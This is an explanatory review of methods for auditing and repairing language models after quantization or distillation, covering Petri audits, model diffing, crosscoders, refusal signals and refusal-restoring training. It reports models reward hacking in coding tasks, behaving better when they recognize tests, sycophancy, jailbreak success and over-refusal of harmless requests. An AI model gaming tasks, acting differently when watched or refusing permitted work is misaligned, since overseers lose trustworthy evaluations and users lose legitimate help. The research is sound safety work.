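Anthropic released an auditing tool called Petri in October 2025. A researcher writes a short seed instruction, for example to test whether a model hides its mistakes from a manager. An auditor model then invents a company, its documents and its software tools, and plays everyone in the scenario except the model under test. A judge model scores the transcript on many dimensions, such as deception and cooperation with misuse. The auditor comes up with details that the researcher might never have considered.

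Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. *Petri 2.0* (Anthropic, 2026) compared successive models from several companies. Two auditors each ran 181 seeds on every model, producing 362 transcripts per model, and three judges scored each transcript. Newer models mostly did better than their predecessors. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 rarely helped with misuse or deceived users, which earlier generations did much more often. Gemini 3 Pro was more likely than Gemini 2.5 Pro to say that it was being tested. Anthropic published confidence intervals but no false alarm rate, so a developer can't tell how much the scores of two equally safe models might differ.

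There is some evidence on errors for Bloom, a related tool that measures how often and how severely a model shows one named behaviour (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, *Bloom*, 2025). According to Rubinlake's *Bloom Assess*, Bloom separated models instructed to have a quirk from ordinary models for nine of ten quirks. The exception was self-promotion, where a manual review found that the ordinary model promoted itself about as often as the instructed one. Quirks that researchers plant are probably easier to detect than a disposition that a conversion has weakened slightly.

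The auditor's instructions can affect the score more than the target does. *Audit tools of the trade* (Slater, Lundqvist et al., 2026) used Petri to test for reward hacking, here meaning that a coding agent uses an unintended workaround to complete an impossible task. With one pairing of auditor and target, the average score, on a scale from 1 to 10, rose from 1.7 to 6.1 when the auditor was given transcripts of the target on a related benchmark. Across pairings, giving the auditor only the benchmark's abstract produced most of the same increase, which suggests that the transcripts helped mainly by indicating what to look for. In another pairing, giving the auditor a real codebase to draw on lowered the score from 4.8 to 1.3. The three judges agreed only moderately (0.63 to 0.75, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance).

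A developer comparing two models should therefore keep the auditor, its instructions and the judges the same. Even then, the conversations will differ, because the auditor reacts to what each model does. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) ran the same 1,500 seeds on an original model and several fine-tuned versions, then compared the scores seed by seed. The audits and a set of multiple-choice questions indicated different changes in the models. One possible reason, which the paper did not test, is that a short conversation rarely puts a model under enough pressure to reveal a new disposition.

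*Inoculation Adapters* (2026) compared four models on the same prompts. It pooled the 50 prompts that had drawn the most concerning answers from each model and ran every model on the whole pool. For a conversion, the pool should include prompts from audits of both the original and the converted model. If all the prompts came from audits of the converted model, the pool would over-represent situations in which that model does badly, and the original would look better than it is.

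### Describing the differences between two models

*Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that starts from the models' answers, whereas an auditor with a seed instruction still looks for something in particular. Prompts are grouped by subject, and the original and changed models answer them. A language model compares about 20 pairs of answers from each group and describes a difference in plain words, such as "the second model hedges more". Another language model then scores how well new answers fit the description, without being told which model wrote them. A statistical test keeps the descriptions that distinguish the two models, with a correction meant to limit false ones to about 5% of those kept.

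To check the method, the researchers secretly instructed one copy of a Gemini model to adopt a persona. They tried 36 personas four times each, and in every run at least one description identified the persona. They also compared Llama-3.1-8B with the version DeepSeek distilled from R1. On prompts about personality and values, 108 of 135 proposed differences passed the test. At the intended error rate, about five of the 108 would be false. A person still has to work out which of the rest matter, and many may reflect only the distilled model's habit of reasoning at length.

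A persona is easy to find because it affects almost every answer. But if a habit appears on only 1% of the prompts in a group, a sample of 20 prompts will miss it 82% of the time.

### Replaying real requests

A parallel run can replay logged requests instead of using live ones. This helps with the choice of inputs, because real users ask things that no test designer would. In *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) gave pairs of models 1,000 prompts from WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with chatbots. One of their methods had a language model list the differences between each pair of answers, then grouped similar differences. They checked the results on 500 more prompts.

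The method detected changes between two versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite that Google had not documented. The share of answers containing a table rose from 0.7% to 13.9%, and the share with formatted equations rose from 5.2% to 11.1%. The method also detected harmful advice from an existing Qwen model fine-tuned on risky financial advice, although this difference applied to only 3.4% of the new prompts, or about 17 of the 500.

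The method failed on a Gemma model trained to assume that the user is a woman. It detected only side effects of the training, such as shorter answers. Few of the 1,000 prompts were likely to bring out the assumption, and the model seldom showed it even on those.

A developer can replay far more requests from its own logs, but these contain medical questions, customer records and passwords that people did not send for testing. The developer can limit the risk by running the replay on the servers that already hold the logs and restricting who reads the results. Removing personal details protects people better, but it can remove what triggers a behaviour. If the software replaces every account number with the same placeholder, the supplier's bank details no longer seem to change, so neither model has a reason to stop. Giving each account its own fake number would avoid this.

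Logs also reflect how people used the original model. Users who learned that it refused certain requests may have stopped making them. Logs also have no examples of uses that only the conversion makes practical. Tasks that involve tools are harder to replay. If the converted model opens a file that the original never opened, the logs don't contain the file's contents, so someone has to simulate them.

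### Features found in only one model

Kempf and colleagues think that access to the Gemma model's activations might have exposed the assumption that its answers concealed. A crosscoder is a tool for comparing the activations of two models. It is a small network that learns a dictionary of features, patterns that often correspond to a recognizable idea. Both models read the same text, and the crosscoder tries to rebuild the activations of each from a few active features:

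$$h^A \approx \sum_j f_j\,d_j^A + b^A, \qquad h^B \approx \sum_j f_j\,d_j^B + b^B$$

Here $h^A$ and $h^B$ are the two models' activations, and $b^A$ and $b^B$ are constants. Both models share $f_j$, which measures how active feature $j$ is, but each has its own direction for the feature, $d_j^A$ or $d_j^B$. If $d_j^B$ shrinks to zero during training, feature $j$ seems to exist only in model A. Researchers read the texts that activate the feature most to guess its meaning, then add its direction to the model's activations to see whether the behaviour changes as expected.

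Many of the differences that a crosscoder finds between two models are false. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) compares the base and chat versions of Gemma-2-2B. A standard crosscoder labelled 3,176 features as specific to the chat model, but most were also present in the base model. The paper attributes this to two problems. Standard training penalizes long directions, so it can shrink a feature's weak direction in the base model to zero even though the base model uses that feature. The crosscoder can also represent one idea as a single feature in the chat model and as a combination of other features in the base model.

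Replacing the penalty with a limit on how many features can be active at once removed most of the false features. Several of the remaining features were related to refusal, each with its own kind of trigger. But the dictionary was still incomplete. When Minder and colleagues used all its features to make the base model's activations resemble the chat model's, they closed 78% of the gap in output probabilities near the start of an answer, but only 59% over full answers.

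Crosscoders can also compare models with different architectures. In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) reserved 5% of the dictionary (about 6,550 features) for each model and let the two models share the rest. They found a feature for agreeing with the Chinese Communist Party in Qwen3-8B and one for American exceptionalism in Llama-3.1-8B. They also found an unexpected feature in OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b that controlled refusals on copyright grounds, and strengthening it made the model refuse to give a recipe for a peanut butter sandwich.

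Most of the features reserved for one model did not correspond to any meaningful difference in behaviour, and Jiralerspong and Bricken recommend the method only as a first screen. Results also varied with the random seed. The Communist Party feature appeared in all three training runs, but the American exceptionalism feature appeared in only two.

Converted models may be especially difficult to compare. All the models in these comparisons were transformers, so nobody has shown that a crosscoder works between a transformer and its linear-attention version. In preliminary tests, Jiralerspong and Bricken also had trouble with pairs as similar as a base model and its fine-tuned version, and a converted model is usually very similar to its original. Reserving features for each model also causes a problem, because training pushes the crosscoder to use those features even if the models barely differ.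 Running it on the original and a null build would show how many "differences" it reports when the models are almost the same.

### Danger signals and refusals

A model can recognize a dangerous request without refusing it, or refuse for some other reason. *Silent Alarm* (Prosvirnin, Minchenkov and colleagues, 2026) measures recognition and refusal separately. Just before a model starts its answer, the paper estimates which words each layer is preparing the model to say. It counts how many of the top 100 come from a fixed list of 170 words about refusal, risk and illegality, then sums the counts across layers. The danger signal is the probability that a random dangerous request has a higher count than a random harmless one, so 0.5 means no recognition and 1 means perfect separation. The harmless requests also contain alarming words, so a model can't score well by reacting to vocabulary alone.

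They tested 313 dangerous and 320 harmless requests at several precisions. The modified Qwen3-4B in this table is a public version whose refusal direction someone had removed:

| Model | Danger signal, full → four bits | Refused (%), full → four bits | Harmful answers (%), full → four bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.895 → 0.854 | 38.3 → 40.3 | 20.4 → 18.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.979 → 0.973 | 75.4 → 78.9 | 6.7 → 5.4 |
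| Gemma-2-9B | 0.975 → 0.975 | 95.8 → 96.2 | 2.2 → 2.2 |
| Qwen3-4B, modified | 0.593 → 0.679 | 0.0 → 0.0 | 90.4 → 87.5 |

At four bits, Qwen3-1.7B's danger signal weakened, but the model refused about six more dangerous requests than before, so a refusal test would have found nothing wrong. The modified Qwen3-4B's signal grew stronger, but the model still refused nothing. Prosvirnin and colleagues suggest that rounding partly undid the edit that had removed the refusal direction, much as it can undo unlearning. At eight bits, no model's signal changed by more than about 0.01.

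They hope a weaker signal can give early warning of failures that current attacks don't expose. That is plausible, but they did not test whether the four-bit Qwen3-1.7B fails more often under stronger attacks. As with Kaya's measurements of the refusal direction, a drop in the signal justifies testing a build more thoroughly, but not rejecting it.

### How many trials can rule out a rare failure

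Suppose none of these methods finds a problem. If a model fails on a share $p$ of requests, the probability of seeing no failures in $n$ independent trials is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ that makes this probability 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

After 300 trials without a failure, a developer can rule out failure rates above about 1%. Ruling out rates above 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trials without a failure. If one of $n$ trials fails, the upper bound on the rate rises to about $4.7/n$, so ruling out the same rates takes about 47,000 trials. Detecting a change between two rare rates takes even more trials. A developer would need roughly 235,000 independent trials of each model to have an 80% chance of noticing that a failure rate had doubled from 1 to 2 in 10,000.

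The formula assumes that the trials are independent. A developer could run 100 scenarios 300 times each to get 30,000 trials, but if the scenario largely determines whether the model fails, this is closer to 100 independent trials, which give a bound of 3%. A common approximation divides the number of trials by $1 + (m-1)\rho$, where $m$ is the number of runs per scenario and $\rho$ is the correlation between their results. Even with a correlation of 0.1, the 30,000 runs are equivalent to only about 970 independent trials, and the bound is 0.3% instead of 0.01%. Petri's 362 transcripts per model came from 181 seeds, so they are not fully independent either.

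The bound also applies only to the kind of requests in the test. If one request in 1,000 involves a supplier whose bank details have changed, 30,000 random requests include about 30 such cases. Even if the model handles all 30 correctly, it could still approve the payment in up to 10% of such cases. Passing a test of 300 varied cases of this kind would lower that bound to 1%, but the developer would first have to think of testing them, whereas random requests can uncover a problem nobody expected.

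A model that recognizes tests weakens the result further. If it recognizes a share $r$ of the trials and always behaves well in those, only the remaining $(1-r)n$ trials are informative, and the bound becomes

$$p \approx \frac{3}{(1-r)\,n}.$$

If a model recognizes 90% of tests as tests ($r = 0.9$), 30,000 trials without a behaviour rule out only rates above 1 in 1,000 for requests the model takes to be real. If it recognizes every test, the trials rule out no rate for those requests. Nobody can measure $r$ directly, because a model may recognize a test without saying so. Conversion could also change $r$. A converted model that recognizes fewer tests might look less safe than the original, even if the two behave identically with real users.

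Auditors can make their scenarios more realistic. When Anthropic gave the auditor system prompts, tool definitions and code from real deployments, its audits were judged more realistic in 32.8% of comparisons, up from 4.6%. The target's rate of reward hacking did not change significantly, although Slater and colleagues saw it fall in three of four pairings when they used similar materials. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes a simulation the institute built of a coding agent working inside an AI company.

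Making test scenarios more realistic can have side effects. In Petri 2.0, rewritten seeds and a filter for implausible scenarios led Claude models to show awareness of being tested less often, by a median of 47%. Several models also took fewer drastic actions on their own initiative, but this was not necessarily an improvement. Anthropic read the transcripts and found that some models had missed the opportunity to misbehave because the auditor now hid it among ordinary details.

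## Repairing what a conversion damaged

A developer who finds that a conversion has damaged a model can redo the conversion or try to repair the result. If the original model still exists, it can serve as the teacher for a repair, even of behaviour that nobody has described. Most other repairs target one known behaviour, usually refusing harmful requests.

### An earlier version as the teacher

Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* (October 2025) describes repairing a model by using an earlier version of it as the teacher, though the damage came from further training rather than a conversion. The company wanted an assistant that knew its internal documents, so it trained Qwen3-8B on them. The model learned the documents but became worse at following instructions.

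Mixing in ordinary chat data reduced the damage. The company took prompts from Tulu3, a public collection of chat and instruction prompts, and had the untrained Qwen3-8B answer them. But no mixture of documents and chat fully preserved the model's ability to follow instructions. The company then repaired the model as follows:

1. The damaged model (the student) answers Tulu3 prompts, which have nothing to do with the company's documents.
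2. The earlier Qwen3-8B (the teacher) reads each answer and computes the probability it would have given to every token, without writing anything itself.
3. Each token $y_t$ gets a reward of $\log p_T(y_t) - \log p_S(y_t)$, which is positive if the teacher finds the token more likely than the student does.
4. Training makes tokens with high rewards more likely, and the student writes new answers with its updated weights.

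The average of this reward over the student's own samples is the negative reverse KL divergence, so raising the reward brings the student closer to the teacher.

| Model | Questions about the documents (%) | Following instructions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen3-8B | 18 | 85 |
| Trained on documents only | 43 | 45 |
| Trained on 70% documents, 30% chat | 36 | 79 |
| The same model after the repair | 41 | 83 |

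The repair recovered 4 of the 6 points that the mixed model had lost, and its knowledge of the documents improved too. The teacher could not have supplied that knowledge, because it had not been trained on the documents. Perhaps the student had already stored the extra facts and became better at answering questions.

This tests repair on mild damage. Most of the protection came from the chat data, which accounts for the difference between 45% and 79%. Thinking Machines Lab does not report repairing the model that fell to 45%, and it gives no confidence intervals.

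Training the student on fixed answers from the earlier version can also cause damage. When the company fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on its own answers, the model became worse at following instructions. The suggested explanation is that any finite batch of answers differs a little from the model's true probabilities, so training on it changes the model slightly. The fixed answers then no longer match what the model would write, and the errors build up. On-policy distillation can correct this drift because the student keeps writing new answers while the teacher stays the same.

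### Why this can restore behaviour nobody described

Suppose a converted model receives an invoice with changed bank details. It starts to approve the payment with probability 0.95 and to ask a question with probability 0.05, compared with 0.10 and 0.90 for the original model. The reward is $\log 0.10 - \log 0.95 = -2.25$ for approving and $\log 0.90 - \log 0.05 = +2.89$ for asking, so training makes the question more likely. The developer needs only a prompt that brings up the situation, and does not have to label either answer or write a rule about bank details.

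That requirement is also the main limit. If a situation comes up in one prompt in 100,000, a run of 1,000 steps with 64 prompts each will include it 0.64 times on average. Tulu3 prompts may never include it. The company tested the repair on instruction following, a well-known behaviour with a standard test. The method should also recover behaviour that nobody has described, but this still needs an experiment.

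Training can change a model's behaviour on prompts unlike those it was trained on. In another experiment, Thinking Machines Lab trained a student on 5,120 attempts at a single maths problem, and the student roughly matched its teacher on a whole maths competition. But the teacher's way of reasoning was useful on every problem in that competition. A maths problem gives a model no reason to question a supplier's bank details, so training on maths would probably not restore that disposition. Developers are more likely to restore it if they use prompts from real requests and from audits of the original model.

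Reverse KL also does little to bring back a behaviour the student has almost entirely lost. The company therefore trains the student on written examples first, which makes the missing responses possible again, and then uses on-policy distillation. For a conversion, those examples could be the original model's own answers.

The teacher's scores can also become less useful partway through an answer. In one of the company's examples, a student treated a question about ice cubes in a frying pan as plain arithmetic. The teacher penalized the words that led to the mistake but not the wrong final answer, because those words had already made it predictable. *EOPSA* (2026) describes a similar problem in safety training, where the teacher's guidance collapses late in an answer that began badly. If a converted model has already written "Payment approved", the original may continue in the same way, so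 most of the useful correction comes in the first few words.

*Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* reports that on-policy distillation works only when the teacher and student have compatible ways of thinking and the teacher offers something the student lacks. When the original model teaches its converted copy, the two should usually meet the first condition, and they meet the second wherever the conversion did damage.

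### Keeping some weights of a quantized model precise

Retraining is less convenient for a four-bit model. If the developer rounds the weights again afterwards, the rounding adds new errors and may erase small repairs, as it seems to erase some unlearning. Researchers have instead tried storing the most important weights more precisely.

Al Hakim, Wicaksono and Koto (2026), in *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection*, choose which weights to protect by giving each weight $\theta$ a score:

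$$\text{score}(\theta) = I_{\text{safe}}(\theta) - \beta\, I_{\text{gen}}(\theta)$$

Each $I$ is the average squared gradient of a loss, which measures how strongly a small change in the weight affects that loss. They compute $I_{\text{safe}}$ on harmful requests and $I_{\text{gen}}$ on ordinary instructions, so a high score means a weight matters more for safety than for general ability. They add this score to a similar one for stereotypes, keep the 60% of weights with the highest totals at 16 bits, and quantize the rest to four bits with AWQ.

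They tested three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The most striking results are for Llama-3.1-8B on MultiJail, a set of harmful requests in several languages:

| Safe answers (%) | English | Korean | Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 83.3 | 15.2 | 31.9 |
| Ordinary AWQ | 80.6 | 9.6 | 24.7 |
| AWQ with protected weights | 90.3 | 66.1 | 89.1 |

These gains are too large to count as preservation. Protecting a weight keeps its original value, so a perfect repair would have returned the Korean score to 15.2%, but it rose to 66.1%. Rounding the other 40% of the weights may have pushed the model towards refusal, as four-bit rounding did to Llama-3.2-3B in Kaya's study. The model may also have started refusing too many harmless requests, which the safety tests don't count. Al Hakim and colleagues did find that general helpfulness in English stayed about the same and that results on stereotypes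 mostly stayed level or improved.

The method also loses much of the benefit of quantization. With 60% of the weights at 16 bits and 40% at four, the average is 11.2 bits per weight, so the file is only 30% smaller than the original and larger than an eight-bit build, which would probably need no repair. Protecting only 20% of the weights lowers the average to 6.4 bits. In Llama-3.1-8B, attack success on one set of harmful requests was still lower than in the original model (4.8% compared with 6.1%), but accuracy on multiple-choice safety questions fell by 2.7 points.

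### Repairing refusals lost through a quantized cache

Quantizing only a model's cache of earlier tokens can also make it stop refusing some requests it previously refused. *The Channel Geometry of Refusal*, the version of Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou's study presented at the ICML 2026 conference, reports recovering up to 97% of the lost refusals without retraining.

The cache stores a list of numbers for each token, and each position in the list is called a channel. As with weights, a shared rounding step that suits the largest channels is too coarse for the small ones. If refusals depend on small channels, giving each channel its own step should protect them. If refusals depend on the large channels, it won't help much. Xu and colleagues use this idea to choose a repair:

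1. They quantize the cache of one layer at a time and count how many of the original's refusals disappear.
2. They count how many layers cause substantial losses.
3. At the worst layer, they compare one shared step with a separate step for each channel. In Qwen2.5-7B, the shared step lost 68.8% of refusals, and separate steps reduced this loss by 54.5%, to about 31%.
4. If separate steps help a lot, they give each group of 64 channels its own step throughout the cache. Otherwise, they keep the most sensitive layers at 16 bits. Some models need both.

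The diagnosis takes about 35 minutes on one graphics card. They then tested the repairs on AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful requests:

| Model | Bits in the cache | Refusals lost (%), before → after repair | Share recovered (%) | Extra cache memory (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4 | 90.3 → 1.9 | 97.8 | 7 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 2 | 91.8 → 2.7 | 97.0 | about 3 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 3 | 43.8 → 6.9 | 84.2 | 47 |
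| Mixtral-8x7B | 4 | 10.2 → 4.2 | 59.0 | about 3 |
| Mistral-7B | 4 | 15.2 → 7.3 | 52.0 | about 3 |

The headline figure is the best case, and the median recovery was about 85% across the eight models that had lost a substantial share of refusals. In Mistral-7B, the repair restored only about half of the lost refusals, a loss that ordinary quality scores had not revealed. The result also depends on the prompts, since the same repair of Qwen2.5-7B recovered 85% of lost refusals on a smaller set of prompts that the researchers wrote.

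In some cases, the repair probably restored much more than safety. Even with a six-bit cache, Qwen2.5-7B's score for following instructions fell from 69.5% to 16.8%, so the whole model had broken down. The main recovery figures count only refusals, so a model that refused every request would score perfectly. They would therefore miss the excessive refusals that heavy cache quantization can cause. At two bits, Yi-1.5-9B complied with many unsafe requests and also refused 85.2% of safe ones, up from 2.0%.

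Keeping more layers at high precision doesn't always help. Qwen2.5-7B lost 0.6% of its refusals with the first three layers at 16 bits, but 5.8% with the first four. Xu and colleagues suspect that a high-precision layer followed by a low-precision one can be worse than two low-precision ones, so a developer needs to test each combination.

### Teaching a distilled model to refuse again

A distilled model has full-precision weights, so developers can retrain it. Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation*, tested a method called OPSA on five reasoning models, including two that DeepSeek distilled from R1. The teacher is a frozen copy of the student with an extra instruction, which is to refuse on harmful prompts and to help on harmless ones. The student answers without this instruction, and the teacher scores each token.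 Training uses an equal mixture of forward and reverse KL divergence.

Fu and colleagues compared 30 candidate instructions and chose the one that turned the most unsafe answers into safe ones, because a weak instruction is a poor basis for teaching a model.

| Model | Harmful answers on HarmBench (%), before → after | Harmless requests refused (%), before → after | Average on maths, science and code (%), before → after |
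|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-1.5B | 88.2 → 25.0 | 0.5 → 8.7 | 61.2 → 60.9 |
| R1-Distill-8B | 70.8 → 4.8 | 0.5 → 8.1 | 73.0 → 71.8 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 83.2 → 4.4 | 0.2 → 7.6 | 51.7 → 48.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 63.0 → 0.3 | 0.0 → 20.8 | 71.4 → 72.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 35.7 → 1.8 | 0.5 → 11.3 | 84.0 → 86.6 |

Refusals rose a lot, and most of the models kept their reasoning ability. But every model also refused many more harmless requests in this test, and Qwen3-1.7B refused about a fifth of them. Refusals changed much less on XSTest, which consists of harmless questions that sound dangerous.

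OPSA did better on average than ThinkSafe, a method designed to avoid repeated sampling (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026, *THINKSAFE*). In ThinkSafe, the model writes its own safe answers once, with an instruction to refuse the harmful prompts, and then trains on that fixed set. With the same prompts, OPSA scored 4 points higher on a combined measure of safety and avoiding needless refusals, and 3 points higher on reasoning, but ThinkSafe is considerably faster.

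*SafeSteer* (Li, An and colleagues, 2026) makes the teacher by adding the refusal direction to the activations of a copy of the model. This teacher refuses almost everything, even a question about who Larry Page is. To keep the student from copying this over-refusal, the method compares the teacher with the unmodified model and selects the 50 tokens that the refusal direction promotes most consistently, such as "Sorry" and "illegal". The student then answers 100 harmful prompts, and the reverse KL loss covers only those 50 tokens.

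| Model | Average attack success (%), before → after | Harmless requests refused (%), before → after | General ability (%), before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 2.9 → 0.9 | 2.2 → 4.0 | 71.7 → 71.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.6 → 1.5 | 1.4 → 2.7 | 68.9 → 69.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 5.3 → 4.1 | 2.1 → 2.2 | 63.6 → 62.9 |
| Llama-3-8B | 3.8 → 3.5 | 1.6 → 1.2 | 63.6 → 63.2 |

The side effects were small, although the Qwen models refused nearly twice as many harmless requests. Llama-3.2-3B's general ability fell by 4.5 points when sampling was more random. The gains for the Llama models were also small.

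SafeSteer has not been tested as a repair, because all four models in its tests were intact chat models that already refused most harmful requests. The method needs a model that can still refuse, so it may work poorly on a student that no longer can. Its results also depend heavily on which tokens are chosen. When Li and colleagues selected tokens from the ordinary Llama-3-8B's answers instead of the steered teacher's, most of the selected tokens were line breaks. Attack success on one benchmark rose from 1% to 75%, because the model had learned to insert blank lines instead of refusing.

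In OPSA and SafeSteer, the teacher is a version of the student that refuses more, not the original model. These methods can therefore add refusals that the original never had, and they don't help restore dispositions that nobody has named.

### Restoring the score without the disposition

Any repair aimed at a known behaviour needs examples of it, and tests that resemble those examples tend to exaggerate its success.

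| Repair | Harmful requests that guided it | Tests of refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Critical weight protection | AdvBench | Other sets of harmful requests |
| Cache repair | Small calibration sets | Mainly AdvBench |
| SafeSteer | 100 requests from PKU-SafeRLHF | Seven sets, including PKU-SafeRLHF |
| OPSA | SafeChain prompts, with candidate instructions compared on HarmBench | Several sets, including HarmBench |

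Separate test prompts help, but most of them are still direct harmful requests. Fu and colleagues tried several kinds of attack on the repaired R1-Distill-8B. Writing the beginning of the model's answer for it succeeded only 0.4% of the time, while jailbreaks written by people succeeded 20.9% of the time. For 98.7% of the harmful tasks, at least one of these jailbreaks worked. The model therefore did not reliably refuse these tasks, despite its low HarmBench rate.

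A score can also improve because the model has become worse. When Xu and colleagues quantized half of Llama-3.1-8B's cache to three bits, the model lost 18 refusals. When they quantized all of it, the model seemed to lose only 8. On 16 requests, only the half-quantized version complied. The judge counted the fully quantized version's answers to these requests as refusals, but they averaged 76 characters and were mostly garbled.

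A repaired model can match the original's refusal rate while refusing different prompts. Developers should therefore compare the models' answers prompt by prompt, and include the damaged model to see what the repair itself changed.

Developers should also keep some kinds of situation out of the repair data entirely and use them for testing. Suppose a developer repairs the invoice behaviour with 1,000 examples of changed bank details. The model may learn to stop whenever the words "bank details" appear, without regaining any general caution about payments. The developer could test it on a supplier whose email address has changed slightly, or on two invoices for the same delivery. If the original model flags these cases and the repaired one doesn't, the repair has restored only part of the disposition.

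A repair can damage unrelated behaviour, so that behaviour needs testing too. Bao's repair of multiple-choice answers, for instance, left the model slightly less like the original on ordinary text.

### When the original is the wrong teacher

Thinking Machines Lab calls reverse KL "unhackable" because a student can score well only by producing outputs that the teacher assigns high probability. This is an advantage over a reward that a model can earn with flattery or tricks, but the student can also learn the teacher's faults. If OpenAI had used the sycophantic GPT-4o of April 2025 as the teacher for a repair, training would have rewarded flattery. In Tang and Yen's experiments, on-policy distillation also passed a willingness to risk hurting people on to students.

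The choice of teacher version matters too. Suppose a developer removes dangerous knowledge from a model, quantizes it, and finds that it follows instructions less well. Using the version from before the removal as the teacher could bring the knowledge back. The version from after the removal but before quantization would be safer.

The original model can be a good teacher for some prompts and a bad one for others. The earlier Qwen3-8B could teach instruction following, but it lacked knowledge of the company's documents. If the repair had included questions about them, training would have pushed the student back towards guessing. A developer can leave out prompts that bring out a known fault in the original, use a different teacher for them, or give the original an extra instruction, as OPSA does with its teacher. These methods work only for faults that someone has noticed, so a broad repair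 may bring back others.
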